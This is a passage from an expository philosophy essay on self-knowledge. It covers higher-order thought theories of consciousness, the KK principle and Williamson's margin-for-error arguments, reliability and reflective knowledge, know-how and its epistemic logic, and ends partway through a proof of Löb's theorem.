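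Researchers also disagree about whether people judge their own answers through a process separate from the one that produces the answers. Timmermans and colleagues report that Maniscalco and Lau compared several kinds of model and found that one in which the judgment about an answer draws on the results of the first judgment did better than one with two separate channels. Timmermans and colleagues' own design is closer to the two-channel model. They object that the models compared describe people's judgments without explaining how a brain learns to make them.

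Rosenthal would probably say that the second network models *metacognition*, the monitoring and assessment of what one knows, which he distinguishes from awareness of a state. A person can be aware of a thought without assessing it, or assess thoughts without being aware of them. For example, when the solution to a problem comes to mind after one has stopped thinking about it, some unconscious process must have recognised it as relevant. The second network assesses the first network's answers, but it need not represent anything like "I see a triangle".

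Cleeremans does not think that a second network would be enough for consciousness. He imagines a talking thermostat that constantly reports the temperature and its own decisions. He denies that it would be conscious, because the reports are just an extra process attached to the old one. He thinks it would also have to learn to care about some temperatures more than others. This is a requirement for experience, and it isn't clear why knowledge should need it, since a clerk who knows thousands of part numbers may not care about any of them.

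Kanai, Takatsuki and Fujisawa (2025), in *Meta-representations as representations of processes*, argue that estimating confidence is too easy to count as the kind of self-representation that consciousness is supposed to need. Many ordinary networks already assign probabilities to their possible answers. Kanai and his co-authors propose that a second network should represent the process by which a first network forms a representation of its input.

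To test this, the researchers trained 600 small networks on each of several collections of images or sounds. Each small network learned to compress 256 numbers into 16 and reconstruct the originals from those 16. They then trained a larger network to compress the weights of these small networks, using 500 from each collection and keeping 100 for testing. The larger network never received the images or sounds, but its compressed descriptions separated the networks trained on images from those trained on sounds.

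So one network can learn something about how another works from its weights alone. But the larger network was more like a linguist studying many strangers than a speaker becoming aware of her own rule, because the researchers gave it the weights and the small networks did not use what it learned. Kanai and colleagues leave open whether any part of the brain represents other parts in this way.

### Thoughts about states that do not exist

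Ned Block objected in *The Higher Order Approach to Consciousness Is Defunct* (2011) that a person might have a higher-order thought about a state she isn't in. Suppose a woman thinks she is seeing something red, and the thought doesn't seem to rest on inference, but nothing in her visual system represents red. According to the theory, it should seem to her exactly as if she were seeing red. Yet it is hard to say which of her states is conscious, because the seeing doesn't exist and the thought is conscious only if she has another thought about it.

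In 1986 Rosenthal answered that such thoughts would be rare and pathological. He now adds that the theory doesn't predict that they ever occur, and that its defenders could stipulate that they don't. With that stipulation, the case would no longer count against the theory, but there would still be no explanation of why a thought about a state could never occur without that state.

Rosenthal's other, more interesting reply is that if awareness can be wrong about what one is seeing, then being aware of a state that doesn't exist is just an extreme case of the same error. People can fail to notice a large change in something they are looking at, and there is evidence that their visual system may register the new feature while they still seem to see the old one. Someone who accepts Rosenthal's argument has to say that what is conscious is how the woman's mind appears to her, and give up the idea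 that her thought must always make some existing state conscious.

The objection is weaker when applied to knowledge. If a man thinks he knows the capital of Mongolia but nothing in him represents the answer, he doesn't consciously know it, because he doesn't know it at all. At most, it seems to him that he does. A higher-order thought can at best make existing knowledge conscious.

### Infants, spots and stones

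Infants and most animals presumably have conscious sensations, but they may be unable to think about their own minds. Rosenthal replies that it takes very little to think that one is in pain. An infant who can tell objects apart and learn how they behave can probably have simple thoughts about them, and a simple thought about a strong sensation need not be harder. He grants that thoughts about one's own beliefs are harder, because they require the concept of a state whose content can be true or false. He concludes that infants and most animals probably have conscious sensations, but that we have little reason to think their beliefs are conscious.

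On this view, a dog that remembers where it buried a bone may know where the bone is without knowing it consciously. Rosenthal doesn't deny that the dog is awake, perceives the garden and acts on what it knows, so this is a weaker reason to reject the theory than some readers will think.

Fred Dretske, in *Conscious Experience* (1993), rejected the transitivity principle itself. He described two arrays of spots that are identical except for one extra spot. A person can look at both long enough to see every spot and still not notice that they differ. In Dretske's view, her two conscious experiences differ by the experience of the extra spot, which she is not aware of having. He held that a conscious state makes us conscious of something else, usually something in the world, and that we need not be conscious of the state.

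A defender of Rosenthal can say that she was aware of her experience in some respects and not others. Rosenthal allows that one can be aware of a sensory state without being aware of all the qualities that distinguish it from other states. She may have thought that she was seeing a lot of spots without having any thought about the extra one. But this leaves Dretske's main question open, because he would say that she saw the extra spot consciously, and Rosenthal would have to say that she saw it unconsciously. Asking her would not settle it, since both expect her to report nothing about the extra spot.

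Dretske distinguishes being aware of a thing from being aware of a fact. The woman in his example saw the extra spot but didn't know that the arrays differed, so this is not a case of conscious knowledge. His general view does apply to knowledge, however. Someone who reads that a bridge is closed is conscious of a fact about the bridge, and on Dretske's account this is enough to make the belief conscious. If he is right, conscious knowledge needs no thought about oneself.

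Another familiar objection is that thinking about a stone doesn't make the stone conscious, so it is unclear why thinking about a mental state should make that state conscious. Rosenthal's account of the "I" suggests a reply. The thought has to be that one is *in* the state, and a stone isn't a state that someone can be in. This reply is incomplete, because having high blood sugar is a state someone can be in, and thinking that one is in it doesn't make it conscious. But Rosenthal's theory applies only to mental states, which he defines as those that are about something or have a sensory quality, and high blood sugar has neither feature.

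The objection may also assume that a state must itself change to become conscious. A woman becomes an aunt when her sister has a child, even if nothing in her changes, and a belief could likewise become conscious just because its owner became aware of it. This is easier to accept for a belief than for a pain. If the pain had no feel before the thought occurred, it is hard to see how the thought could give it one, and if it already had a feel, the thought doesn't seem to be what makes it hurt.

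### What the theory allows speakers to know

Unlike Searle, Rosenthal doesn't require that a mental state be able to become conscious. Higher-order thought theory therefore gives no reason to deny that a speaker knows the rule for "seem". Whether her inner state amounts to knowledge depends on other questions, such as whether Stich is right that knowledge must be available for reasoning. If it does, it is unconscious as long as she has no suitable thought about it.

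She may still know consciously that "the child seems sleeping" is wrong. Dienes and Perner make the same point about artificial grammar experiments, in which people might be conscious of knowing that a string is grammatical but not of knowing the grammar.

According to Cleeremans, some rules could never become directly conscious. He thinks that only patterns of activity can be conscious, and a rule is not a pattern of activity if the brain stores it in the strength of its connections, as a network stores what it has learned in its weights. The speaker could still be aware of the rule's effects and might learn about the rule from them, but she would be inferring it, like the driver who works out that he saw the truck. She would also be relying on a conscious inference if a linguist assured her that she had the rule.

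The case is harder if she reads the rule in a grammar book and feels at once that she has always followed it. Her thought is about herself and doesn't seem to her to rest on inference. Dienes and Perner report that, in Rosenthal's later work, it doesn't matter what causes a higher-order thought as long as it seems immediate. That suggests her knowledge of the rule could become conscious even if she would have felt the same about a false rule. Rosenthal's original paper proposed that the state itself causes the thought about it. On that version, her thought would make the knowledge conscious only if the rule that guides her speech, and not just the grammar book, had helped to produce it.

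## Whether knowing requires knowing that one knows

The KK principle concerns all knowledge, not only the conscious knowledge that Rosenthal's theory is about. If K stands for "she knows that", p for any statement and the arrow for "if ... then", the principle is:

Kp → KKp

According to the KK principle, anyone who knows something also knows that she knows it. So if Ruth knows that Chicago is the largest city in Illinois, she knows that she knows it, knows that she knows that she knows it, and so on without end. Since knowing something usually involves believing it, she would need infinitely many beliefs about herself. Das and Salow, in *Transparency and the KK Principle*, therefore defend a weaker version, on which anyone who knows something is *in a position to know* that she knows it. Roughly, she has everything she needs in order to know that she knows it, but she may never have thought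 about it.

### Hintikka's argument

Jaakko Hintikka defended KK in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), which helped found the logic of knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* reconstructs his argument. In this reconstruction, evidence is *conclusive* if no further inquiry could give a person who has it a reason to stop believing what it supports.

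1. Suppose Ruth's evidence about Chicago leaves open that she doesn't know it is the largest city.
2. Then further inquiry could reveal to her that she doesn't know it.
3. That would give her a reason to stop believing it, since people shouldn't believe what they don't know.
4. So her evidence wasn't conclusive.

If knowledge requires conclusive evidence, anyone who knows something has evidence that they know it. But hardly anyone has conclusive evidence for what they learned from a teacher or an atlas. Hintikka said in 1970 that his argument covered only a very strong concept of knowledge. He thought many philosophers had used this concept, but he didn't recommend it, because conclusive evidence would make further inquiry pointless. When we say that a small child or a dog knows something, we use the everyday concept, so his argument gives no reason to deny that a dog knows where it buried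 a bone.

### The examinee who thinks he is guessing

Colin Radford described an apparent counterexample to KK for everyday knowledge in *Knowledge—By Examples* (1966). Jean, a French-speaking Canadian, insists that he knows no English history. A friend quizzes him anyway. Jean thinks he is guessing, and he gets some answers wrong, but he correctly says that Elizabeth I died in 1603. Later he remembers that he once had to learn such dates. Radford concluded that Jean knew the date all along, because he had learned it and had not forgotten it.

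If Radford is right, Jean knew the date without knowing that he knew it. He doesn't seem to have been in a position to know that he knew it either, since everything he could remember about his education suggested that he was guessing.

Some philosophers deny that Jean knew the date. Most accounts of knowledge require belief, and perhaps he didn't believe it, since he wasn't at all confident of it and would not have relied on it for anything important. David Armstrong replied that Jean did believe it but wasn't aware that he did. Others object that Jean had no right to be sure, because as far as he could tell, "1603" was no better than the answers he got wrong. One might also say that he had only stored the date, and came to know it when he remembered learning it.

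Jean gave his answer because he had learned it, so it was not a lucky guess. In 2013 Blake Myers-Schulz and Eric Schwitzgebel reported that most people they asked about a similar examinee said that she knew the date, while far fewer said that she believed it. This suggests that the everyday concept of knowledge covers Jean, though people might also say that an examinee "knows" an answer just because she gets it right. Experimenters have found many people who say they are guessing and still do better than chance, so cases like Jean's are not only hypothetical.

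### Knowledge as ruling out possibilities

Logicians usually represent a person's knowledge with a set of possible situations, which they call *worlds*. A world is *accessible* from a world w if it is compatible with everything the person knows in w. She knows a statement in w if it is true in every world accessible from w. Every world is accessible from itself, because whatever a person knows is true.

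In these models, KK holds for every statement exactly when accessibility is *transitive*, meaning that if x is accessible from w, and y from x, then y is accessible from w. Timothy Williamson gives a short proof in *The KK Principle and Rotational Symmetry*.

- **If accessibility is transitive, KK holds.** Suppose she knows p in w, and take any world x accessible from w. Every world accessible from x is also accessible from w, so p is true there, and she knows p in x. Since this holds for every such x, she knows in w that she knows p.
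- **If accessibility is not transitive, KK fails.** Suppose x is accessible from w, and y from x, but y is not accessible from w. Let p be true in just the worlds accessible from w. She knows p in w. But p is false in y, so she doesn't know p in x. Since she can't rule out x when she is in w, she doesn't know in w that she knows p.

Perception gives a reason to doubt that accessibility is transitive. If a long line of people stand in order of height, an observer some distance away may see no difference between neighbours, yet easily see that the first person is taller than the last.

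### Williamson's margin for error

Williamson's usual example is Mr Magoo, who judges the heights of distant trees by eye. To simplify, suppose that trees are always a whole number of metres tall and that Magoo can tell two heights apart if and only if they differ by more than one metre. He then knows something about a tree's height only if it would still be true of a tree one metre taller or shorter. Let p be "the tree is at most 10 metres tall".

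| Height | Is p true? | Does he know p? | Does he know that he knows p? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | yes | yes | yes |
| 9 | yes | yes | no |
| 10 | yes | no | no |
| 11 | no | no | no |

When the tree is 9 metres tall, it could be 8, 9 or 10 metres for all Magoo knows. Since p is true at all three heights, he knows p. But if the tree were 10 metres tall, he couldn't rule out 11, so he wouldn't know p. Since he can't rule out 10, he doesn't know that he knows p. Each further level of knowledge requires a tree one metre shorter. To know that he knows that he knows p, Magoo needs a tree of at most 7 metres.

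Anyone in such a model knows everything that follows from what they know, so Magoo's failure to know that he knows p isn't due to laziness or bad logic. He also isn't in a position to know it, because no amount of thought will help him see whether the tree is 9 metres tall or 10.

The margin is supposed to follow from a requirement called *safety*, that a person who knows something couldn't easily have been wrong about it. If Magoo would have judged a slightly taller tree in the same way, and wrongly, then he was merely lucky to be right. The requirement is disputable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats an example from Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh, in which a woman drinks a glass of pure water beside someone who has just won the lottery. If the lottery winner had lost, as she nearly did, she would have put a tasteless poison in the water. The drinker seems to know that her water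 is pure, although she could easily have been wrong.

Williamson also has an argument that needs no table. Suppose Magoo knows this about his own eyesight:

(M) If I know that the tree is at most n metres tall, then it is at most n − 1 metres tall.

Facing the 9-metre tree, he knows that it is at most 10 metres tall. By KK, he knows that he knows this. He can then use M to conclude that it is at most 9 metres tall. If he now knows that, he can repeat the reasoning and conclude that it is at most 8 metres tall, a false conclusion that Williamson attributes to KK.

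One might reply that M covers only what Magoo can learn from a glance. He used M as well as a glance to reach "at most 9", so he can't apply M again. This restriction stops him before he reaches a falsehood, but it still lets him learn too much. By the same reasoning, he could go from knowing that the tree is at least 8 metres tall to knowing that it is at least 9. He would then know its exact height, although he can't see the difference between 9 metres and 10.

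### Normal conditions

Robert Stalnaker and Daniel Greco defend KK with a different account of knowledge. On their view, a person's inner state carries information about the world when conditions are normal, as a working fuel gauge carries information about the tank. Suppose in normal conditions only trees 8, 9 or 10 metres tall look about 9 metres tall to Magoo. Whenever conditions are normal and a tree looks that way to him, he knows it is between 8 and 10 metres tall.

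What he knows then depends on how the tree looks, and it looks the same to him in every world he can't rule out. Accessibility is therefore transitive, and KK holds. M is false on this account, because when a 10-metre tree looks 9 metres tall, he still knows that it is at most 10. His belief would be false if the tree were 11 metres tall, but an 11-metre tree wouldn't normally look 9 metres tall.

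Williamson objects that what counts as normal can vary. Soon after women gained the vote, it may have been normal for women to vote, but not yet normal for this to be normal. If "normally" doesn't imply "normally normally", the argument for KK has a gap.

His other objection is that the account assumes Magoo always knows exactly how the tree looks to him. But a state can carry information that its owner can't read. A person's body carries exact information about her blood pressure, but she still has to measure it. If her brain contained a perfect picture of a clock, she would still have to tell the time from the picture. Syst's wire likewise carried a rule for "b" that the second program couldn't read.

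### Looking at the world to find out what one knows

Das and Salow argue that people can learn that they know something by thinking about the thing itself, without inspecting their own minds. For example, a man wonders before a holiday whether to take his address book. He recalls where each of his friends lives and concludes that he knows all the addresses.

Following Alex Byrne, they describe him as using a rule they call KNOW: if p, believe that you know that p. To *follow* the rule, in their sense, he has to apply it to something he knows, so the conclusion is bound to be true. This holds even though the rule looks bad, given that there are many truths we don't know. If he applies it to something he merely believes, he is only *trying* to follow it.

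This doesn't yet answer Williamson. When Magoo looks at the 9-metre tree and concludes that he knows it is at most 10 metres tall, he is right. If it had been 10 metres tall, he would have concluded the same thing and been wrong. So his belief about himself seems unsafe.

Das and Salow reply that a possible mistake matters only if the person would have made it on the same basis. They imagine a woman who sees a sheep in a field and infers that there is a sheep or a cow there. The sheep nearly escaped a moment earlier. If it had, someone would have kept her from looking and told her, falsely, that there was a sheep, and she would have drawn the same conclusion. She surely knows her conclusion anyway. Das and Salow explain this by saying that she based it on something she *knew*. She would not have known the false story, so a conclusion drawn from it would have had a different basis. If we treat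 KNOW in the same way, Magoo's conclusion is based on applying the rule to something he knew. No false belief could have that basis, so his conclusion is safe.

An opponent could instead say that the basis is inference from a belief formed by *sight*. The woman would still know her conclusion, because she would have heard the false story, but Magoo's belief would be unsafe again. Das and Salow answer that the basis of a belief should explain why it is true. Her conclusion is true because she inferred it from something she knew, and she would have been just as right if an honest neighbour had told her about the sheep.

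Williamson thinks we shouldn't talk about the "same" basis at all, because sameness is transitive and, he argues, similarity is what matters. Suppose someone looks from a distance at a clock with one hand and an unmarked face. Their belief about the hand's position should be comparable with the beliefs they would have had if the hand had moved by one degree, but not if it had moved by 180. Yet if every one-degree step preserved the basis, 180 such steps would too. A transitive relation that treats all positions alike, and holds between nearby positions whenever it holds between more distant ones, must relate either every position to every other or each position only to itself. So Das and Salow can have KK only by using a relation that is too coarse or too fine. This seems a serious difficulty, though it wouldn't trouble someone who thinks the difference between knowing and merely believing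 is important enough to mark a sharp change of basis.

### What the principle would explain

It is odd to say "It's raining, but I don't know whether I know that it is." If people should assert only what they know, the KK principle explains why this is odd. A speaker who knew that it was raining would also know that she knew it, so the second half of her sentence would be false.

San points out in *KK, Knowledge, Knowability* that a weaker principle would do, namely that nobody both knows something and knows that she doesn't know that she knows it. The model of Magoo violates even this. When the tree is 9 metres tall, he knows that it is between 8 and 10. He could not know that he knows this, whatever the tree's height, and he can work that out. So he could truthfully and knowingly say, "It's between 8 and 10 metres, but I don't know whether I know that." Williamson's followers need another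 explanation of why that sentence sounds so bad.

A related sentence, "If I don't know that Padua is in Italy, it is in Italy", seems even worse. In *Abominable KK Failures*, Dorst imagines Kim, an unconfident examinee like Jean, who knows that Padua is in Italy but doesn't know that she knows it. Suppose she is sure of exactly what she knows. Someone who is sure that it will rain, and thinks it might be cold, will be sure that if it is cold it will rain. Similarly, Kim is sure that Padua is in Italy and thinks she might not know it, so she should be sure that if she doesn't know it is in Italy, it is. She should even accept a bet that pays her a cent if Padua is in Italy and costs her a dollar if it isn't, but is called off if she knows where Padua is. Yet she would win only if she didn't know, and then betting would have been irrational. Dorst concludes that we should accept KK and deny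 that anyone could be like Kim.

Such a sentence can make sense, however. When Magoo looks at the 9-metre tree, his knowledge leaves open only one height at which he wouldn't know that the tree is at most 10 metres tall, namely exactly 10 metres. He could therefore reason: "If I don't know that it's at most 10, that's because it's exactly 10, so it is at most 10." This sounds strange without the explanation, but it is hardly absurd. It is much harder to think of a similar explanation for Kim.

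KK might also explain how people coordinate. San describes a team at separate terminals who must all enter the same code to disarm a bomb. If headquarters sends the code on an open channel, they all enter it. If it sends each of them a private message, they all know the code, but each may think that only she has it and do nothing. They don't know that the others know it. If everyone is in the same situation, and everyone knows this, then anyone who can know that she knows the code can also know that the others know it.

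### People who deny that they know that they know

In *KK is Wrong Because We Say So*, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue against KK from the existence of people who reject it. To 1-know something is to know it, to 2-know it is to know that one knows it, and so on. Dudley, a philosopher, says that he knows he has hands but doesn't 100-know it. He says only what he believes, and he never believes what he knows to be false. So he doesn't know that he 100-knows that he has hands. If KK is true, it follows that he doesn't know he has hands. A defender of KK therefore seems forced to say that people who reject KK in this way know next to nothing.

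Greco's *Could KK Be OK?* (2014) suggests a way to defend KK. Greco argues that the standards for "know" vary with the conversation, and that KK holds within each conversation but can fail across them. Dudley might then know that he has hands by everyday standards, but not by the standards he uses when he talks about 100-knowing. Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that some people deny 100-knowing anything. If KK held by the standards these people were using, they would know nothing by those standards.

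The weaker version of KK is compatible with Dudley knowing that he has hands, since he may be in a position to 100-know it without doing so. Goldstein and Hawthorne reply with the example of Justine, who has read a series of brilliant papers against KK. She has good evidence that she isn't even in a position to 100-know that she has hands, and a person isn't usually in a position to know something when she has strong evidence against it. They add that the weaker version can't explain why the remark about rain sounds odd, because someone might be in a position to know that she knows it is raining without knowing that she knows it.

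Perhaps KK's defenders need only the weaker claim that it is *possible* for anyone who knows something to know that she knows it. San proves that if this is always possible, and it is also always possible for someone who doesn't know something to know that she doesn't, then the full KK principle follows. It also follows that whenever people don't know something, they know that they don't, which almost nobody accepts.

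### Having a view of one's own reliability

Knowing that one knows might matter because it involves understanding why one's beliefs can be trusted. In *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985), Laurence BonJour describes Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant about certain matters. Norman has no evidence for or against clairvoyance, or for thinking that he has it. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour argues that Norman doesn't know this, because he has no reason to hold the belief and, from his own point of view, it would be an accident if it were true.

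In Keith Lehrer's example, a surgeon puts a device in Mr Truetemp's head without telling him. The device measures the temperature and makes him think of the correct figure. He thinks that it is 104 degrees and never wonders why he thinks so. Lehrer grants that Truetemp has correct information but denies that he knows the temperature, because Truetemp has no idea whether such thoughts are reliable.

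KK doesn't give either man what he lacks. If Norman's belief were knowledge, he could apply the rule KNOW to it and conclude that he knows the President is in New York. This second belief would also count as knowledge on Das and Salow's argument, but he would still have no idea how he came by the first. Conversely, Magoo can know exactly how good his eyesight is and still not know that he knows the tree is at most 10 metres tall. So a person can know that he knows something without having a view of his own reliability, and can have such a view without knowing that he knows.

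Alvin Goldman explained Norman's failure differently. An ordinary adult has plenty of reason to distrust a belief with no apparent source, and Norman ignores that reason. If Goldman is right, Norman's case doesn't show that every knower needs a view of her own reliability. A honeybee that represents the sun's course has no such reason to ignore.

Ernest Sosa partly agrees with both sides. In *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007), he compares believing with archery. An arrow may hit the target because of the archer's skill, or because two gusts of wind happen to cancel out. *Animal knowledge* is belief that is true because of the believer's competence. *Reflective knowledge* also requires a competent grasp of the fact that one's belief has this source. On this view, a dog can know where its bone is, but a person who also understands why she can trust her memory has a better kind of knowledge.

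Hilary Kornblith doubts that reflecting on a belief makes it better. In *On Reflection* (2012), he argues that reflection is just another way of forming beliefs, with errors of its own. People who examine why they believe something often invent good reasons and end up more confident without being more accurate. He also argues that requiring reflection leads to a regress, because if a belief isn't good enough until its owner has reflected on it, the belief she reaches by reflecting needs reflection too, and so on. If that second belief is acceptable without further reflection, it is unclear why the first was not.

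The regress shows that not all knowledge can require reflection, but Sosa doesn't claim that all knowledge does. One round of checking can also be useful by itself, as when an auditor finds mistakes in a company's accounts although nobody audits her. This works only if she doesn't make the same mistakes as the bookkeeper. Whether reflection improves a person's beliefs therefore depends on how independent it is of the processes that produced them.

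Salow argues in *Iterated Knowledge Isn't Better Knowledge* that someone can go from having only one level of knowledge available to having as many as she likes without her knowledge getting any better.

### Knowers with no idea of themselves

If KK is true without qualification, a system that can't represent itself knows nothing, because to know anything it would have to know that it knows, and that is knowledge about itself. Syst would then have no knowledge, and neither, probably, would bees or very young infants.

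Das and Salow's version has no such consequence. They exempt anyone who has no concept of herself or of knowledge, because she can't think the thought "I know that p". Similarly, they don't expect someone to be able to know everything that follows from what she knows if she lacks the concepts for it. They also exempt knowledge that a person can't use in reasoning. In one of their examples, a man knows a friend's phone number only in the sense that he can dial it without thinking. He can't infer that it contains two sixes or that he knows it. A speaker can't use her rule for "seem" in reasoning either, so even if Das and Salow are right about KK, she might know the rule without being in a position to know that she does.

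Second-order knowledge may require little of a system that can already reason with what it knows. The system needs concepts of itself and of knowledge, and it has to follow the rule KNOW, but it doesn't have to inspect its own workings. Das and Salow add that it need not know that it is following KNOW, just as people follow rules of grammar without knowing that they do. A formal machine can print statements about what it has proved without having any concept of itself, so producing the right sentence is not enough for second-order knowledge.

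If Williamson is right, even a perfect reasoner with a full idea of himself can know something without being in a position to know that he knows it. That removes one reason to deny knowledge to a system with no self-representation, but it doesn't prove that such a system can know anything. Magoo does know that he knows p when the tree is short enough, so someone could accept Williamson's argument and still hold that only creatures capable of knowing that they know can know anything.

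BonJour and Lehrer would deny knowledge to a system with no view of its own reliability. Having such a view might not require a rich idea of oneself. If Truetemp noticed that the thoughts about temperature that come to him are usually right, he would have a reason to trust them. To notice this, he would have to be able to pick out those thoughts as a kind that occurs in him. Sosa would grant animal knowledge to a system that can't do this, and Kornblith would say that animal knowledge is simply knowledge.

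## What a system can know about its own abilities and its own program

The woman who fell off a boat and found herself swimming seems to have known how to swim for years without knowing that she could. Whether that is right depends on what know-how is. If it is a disposition to act in certain ways, it need not involve any knowledge about herself. But some philosophers think know-how is a form of knowing that something is true, and that what a swimmer knows is partly a fact about herself.

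### Dispositions, or knowledge of a way

Ryle took know-how to be a complex of dispositions. In *The Concept of Mind*, he considers how onlookers could tell whether a soldier who hits the bull's-eye is skilled or just lucky. A skilled marksman will hit the target again, or come close, even if the wind picks up. He steadies his breathing before he fires, corrects his aim after a miss, and can tell the man next to him how much to allow for the wind. For Ryle, having the skill consists in being ready to do such things, so the onlookers don't need to guess at hidden thoughts.

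The pianist with a broken arm in Yanjing Wang's *Beyond knowing that* (2016) still has her know-how, like the swimmer with her arm in plaster. This is consistent with Ryle's view, because circumstances can prevent something from showing a disposition it has. A glass packed in foam is still fragile. John Bengson and Marc Moffett describe a harder case, in which a novice skater called Irina is quite wrong about how to do a certain jump. A neurological oddity makes her move differently from how she thinks she is moving, so she lands the jump whenever she tries. She can do it, but she doesn't seem to know how. Ryle's best reply is probably that she lacks most of the dispositions that go with the skill. If she started to miss the jump, she couldn't work out what to change, and her advice would make other skaters fall.

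Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in *Knowing How* (2001) that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is the case. They start from the grammar of sentences about knowing where and knowing how. To know where to buy a newspaper, a person has to know of some place that it is a place for her to buy one. Similarly, she knows how to swim if she knows of some way of moving that it is a way for her to swim. The understood subject of "to swim" refers to her in the first person, as does the understood subject of "to win" in "she wants to win". A runner who hopes that the woman in lane four will win, without realising that she is that woman, doesn't thereby want to win. If Stanley and Williamson are right, everyone who knows how to do something has first-person knowledge about herself.

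An obvious objection is that a beginner can watch an instructor swim and learn that *that* is a way for her to swim. She now has the knowledge, but she would still sink. Stanley and Williamson answer that she has to think of the way of swimming under a *practical mode of presentation*, just as the runner has to think of herself in the first person and not as the woman in lane four. But nobody has explained what it is to think of swimming practically, except by saying that someone who does so can normally swim. Ryle could accept that and say that the dispositions alone account for knowing how to swim. The grammar also gives Stanley and Williamson less support in other languages. In French, a person who can swim "sait nager", literally "knows to swim", with no word for "how".

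The woman on the boat is also awkward for Stanley and Williamson. They have to say that she knew, of a certain way of moving, that it was a way for her to swim. But then it is unclear why she couldn't conclude that she was able to swim. They could reply that she had this knowledge only in its practical form and couldn't combine it with her other beliefs until she was in the water. That seems a fair description of her, but it makes her knowledge look like the states that Stich calls subdoxastic. Know-how would always refer to the person who has it, but she might not be able to use that reference to think about herself.

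### Three things to know about a safe

Logicians who study planning mostly leave skill aside and ask what a person has to know to reach a goal. In *Constructive Knowledge*, Jamroga and Ågotnes describe a robber in front of a safe. The right code opens the safe, and a wrong one shuts the vault door and traps him. To keep the numbers simple, suppose the code has four digits, which gives 10,000 possibilities, and the right one is 2308.

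*Together We Know How to Achieve* (Naumov and Tao, 2017) gives formulas for three conditions that the robber might satisfy. Let p be "the safe is open".

- **Sp**: some action available to him opens the safe.
- **KSp**: he knows that some action available to him opens it.
- **Hp**: he knows how to open it.

The robber can press any four keys, and pressing 2, 3, 0 and 8 would open the safe, so Sp is true. He also knows that safes of this type always open to some code, so KSp is true. But Hp is false, because he doesn't know the code and would have one chance in 10,000 of guessing it. If he suspected that the banker had disconnected the keypad, KSp would be false too, although Sp would still be true if he was wrong.

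Moving one symbol also shows the difference between KSp and Hp. Here O(x) means that typing x opens the safe, and "∃x" means "there is an x such that".

K∃x O(x): he knows that there is a code that opens the safe.

∃x K O(x): there is a code that he knows opens the safe.

Philosophers call the knowledge in the first formula *de dicto* and the knowledge in the second *de re*. The first formula requires only that every possible world he can't rule out contains a working code, which could be 0000 in one and 9999 in another. The second requires the same code to work in all of them. *Strategically Knowing How* (Fervari, Herzig and colleagues, 2017) points out that Stanley and Williamson's account of know-how has the second form. When a linguist assures the speaker that she has some rule for "seem", her knowledge about the rule is only *de dicto*.

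Without the vault door, the robber could try every code, and at ten seconds each he would finish in less than 28 hours. He would therefore know how to open the safe without knowing the code, because a plan can have several steps, and later steps can depend on what he learns from earlier ones. Fervari and colleagues give the example of a doctor who can cure a patient's pain with pills if the patient doesn't have a certain allergy, and with surgery if he does. If she can test for the allergy, she knows how to cure him, even before she knows which treatment he needs. If there is no test, she knows only that some treatment would work.

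In their logic, if someone knows how to get into a position where she would know how to achieve a goal, she already knows how to achieve it. This makes sense for the doctor. But someone who has never swum could reach the far bank of a river by taking lessons for six months and then swimming across. By this definition she knows how to reach the far bank, though she doesn't know how to swim. The logic also counts people as knowing how to achieve whatever they already know to be true, since they can achieve it by doing nothing. It is a logic of reaching goals, and it does not settle the dispute between Ryle and his critics.

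More recent work in logic treats skills as something a person can reason about. Suppose the robber finds a note that gives the code in Georgian, which he can't read. *Epistemic Skills* (2025) distinguishes three things that might be true of him. He might know that some skill would let him find out the code, without knowing which. There might be a skill that would let him know the code if he had it, whether or not he realises this. Or he might know that reading Georgian is the skill he needs, and only in that case could he look for a teacher.

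### Why know-how seems to bring knowledge of itself

In both Naumov and Tao's logic and that of Fervari and colleagues, anyone who knows how to do something knows that she knows how:

Hp → KHp

On their definition, a person knows how to open the safe if a single plan would work in every situation that she can't tell apart from her own. Both logics assume that if she can't tell either of two situations apart from a third, she can't tell them apart from each other. So in any situation she can't rule out now, she would be unable to rule out exactly the same situations. If one plan works in all of them, then in each of them she knows how to open the safe, so she knows that she knows how. By similar reasoning, if she doesn't know how, she knows that she doesn't.

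Williamson rejects this assumption about indistinguishable situations in the case of the KK principle, and his Mr Magoo example can be used against it here too. Magoo has to choose a ladder to climb a tree. A short ladder works only for trees of up to 10 metres, and a long one only for trees of 11 metres or more. When the tree is 9 metres tall, the short ladder works for every height he can't rule out, so he knows how to climb it. But for all he knows, the tree is 10 metres tall. If it were, he couldn't rule out 11 metres, and neither ladder would be sure to work. So he doesn't know that he knows how to climb it.

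The woman on the boat also seems to know how without knowing that she does, but in her case the reason is a forgotten ability, not a problem with her eyesight. The logicians' definition excludes such cases. Wang says in *A Logic of Knowing How* (2015) that a person may have more abilities than he realises, and that knowing how requires him to guarantee the goal *knowingly*, using abilities he is aware of. On that definition, she didn't know how to get back to the boat until she noticed that she was swimming. So Hp → KHp describes planning by people who have an accurate list of what they can do. It is not evidence that a skill always comes with knowledge of having it.

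The principle can hold even when no individual has the second-order knowledge. Suppose one robber knows the first two digits of a safe's four-digit code and another knows the last two. Each has 100 possible codes left, but together they have enough information to identify the right one. Naumov and Tao say that a group knows whatever follows from its members' combined information. By this standard, the two robbers together know how to open the safe and know that they know how. Yet each may believe that the other has no idea of the code, and they may leave without opening the safe.

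### What arithmetic can prove about its own proofs

A program can also have information about the rules it runs on. The oldest exact results of this kind concern Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for adding and multiplying whole numbers. Kurt Gödel showed how to give every sentence and every proof a number, so that a statement about numbers can also be a statement about what is provable. Let □p be the arithmetical statement that p is provable in Peano arithmetic. Then arithmetic proves

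□p → □□p

for every sentence p. A proof is a finite series of steps, and checking it is a mechanical task that arithmetic can describe. So if there is a proof of p, there is also a proof that there is a proof of p. This looks just like the KK principle, with "provable" in place of "known".

Arithmetic cannot prove in general that what it proves is true. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it proves "□p → p" (if p is provable in arithmetic, then p) only when it also proves p itself.

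1. By Gödel's method, we can construct a sentence L that arithmetic proves to be equivalent to "□L → p".
2. If L is provable, then so is "□L → p". The statement □L is provable too, because a provable sentence is always provably provable. So p is provable. Arithmetic can carry out this reasoning, and therefore proves □L → □p.
3. Together with □p → p, this gives □L → p.
4. That is equivalent to L, so arithmetic proves L.
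5. It therefore also proves □L, and by step 3 it proves p.

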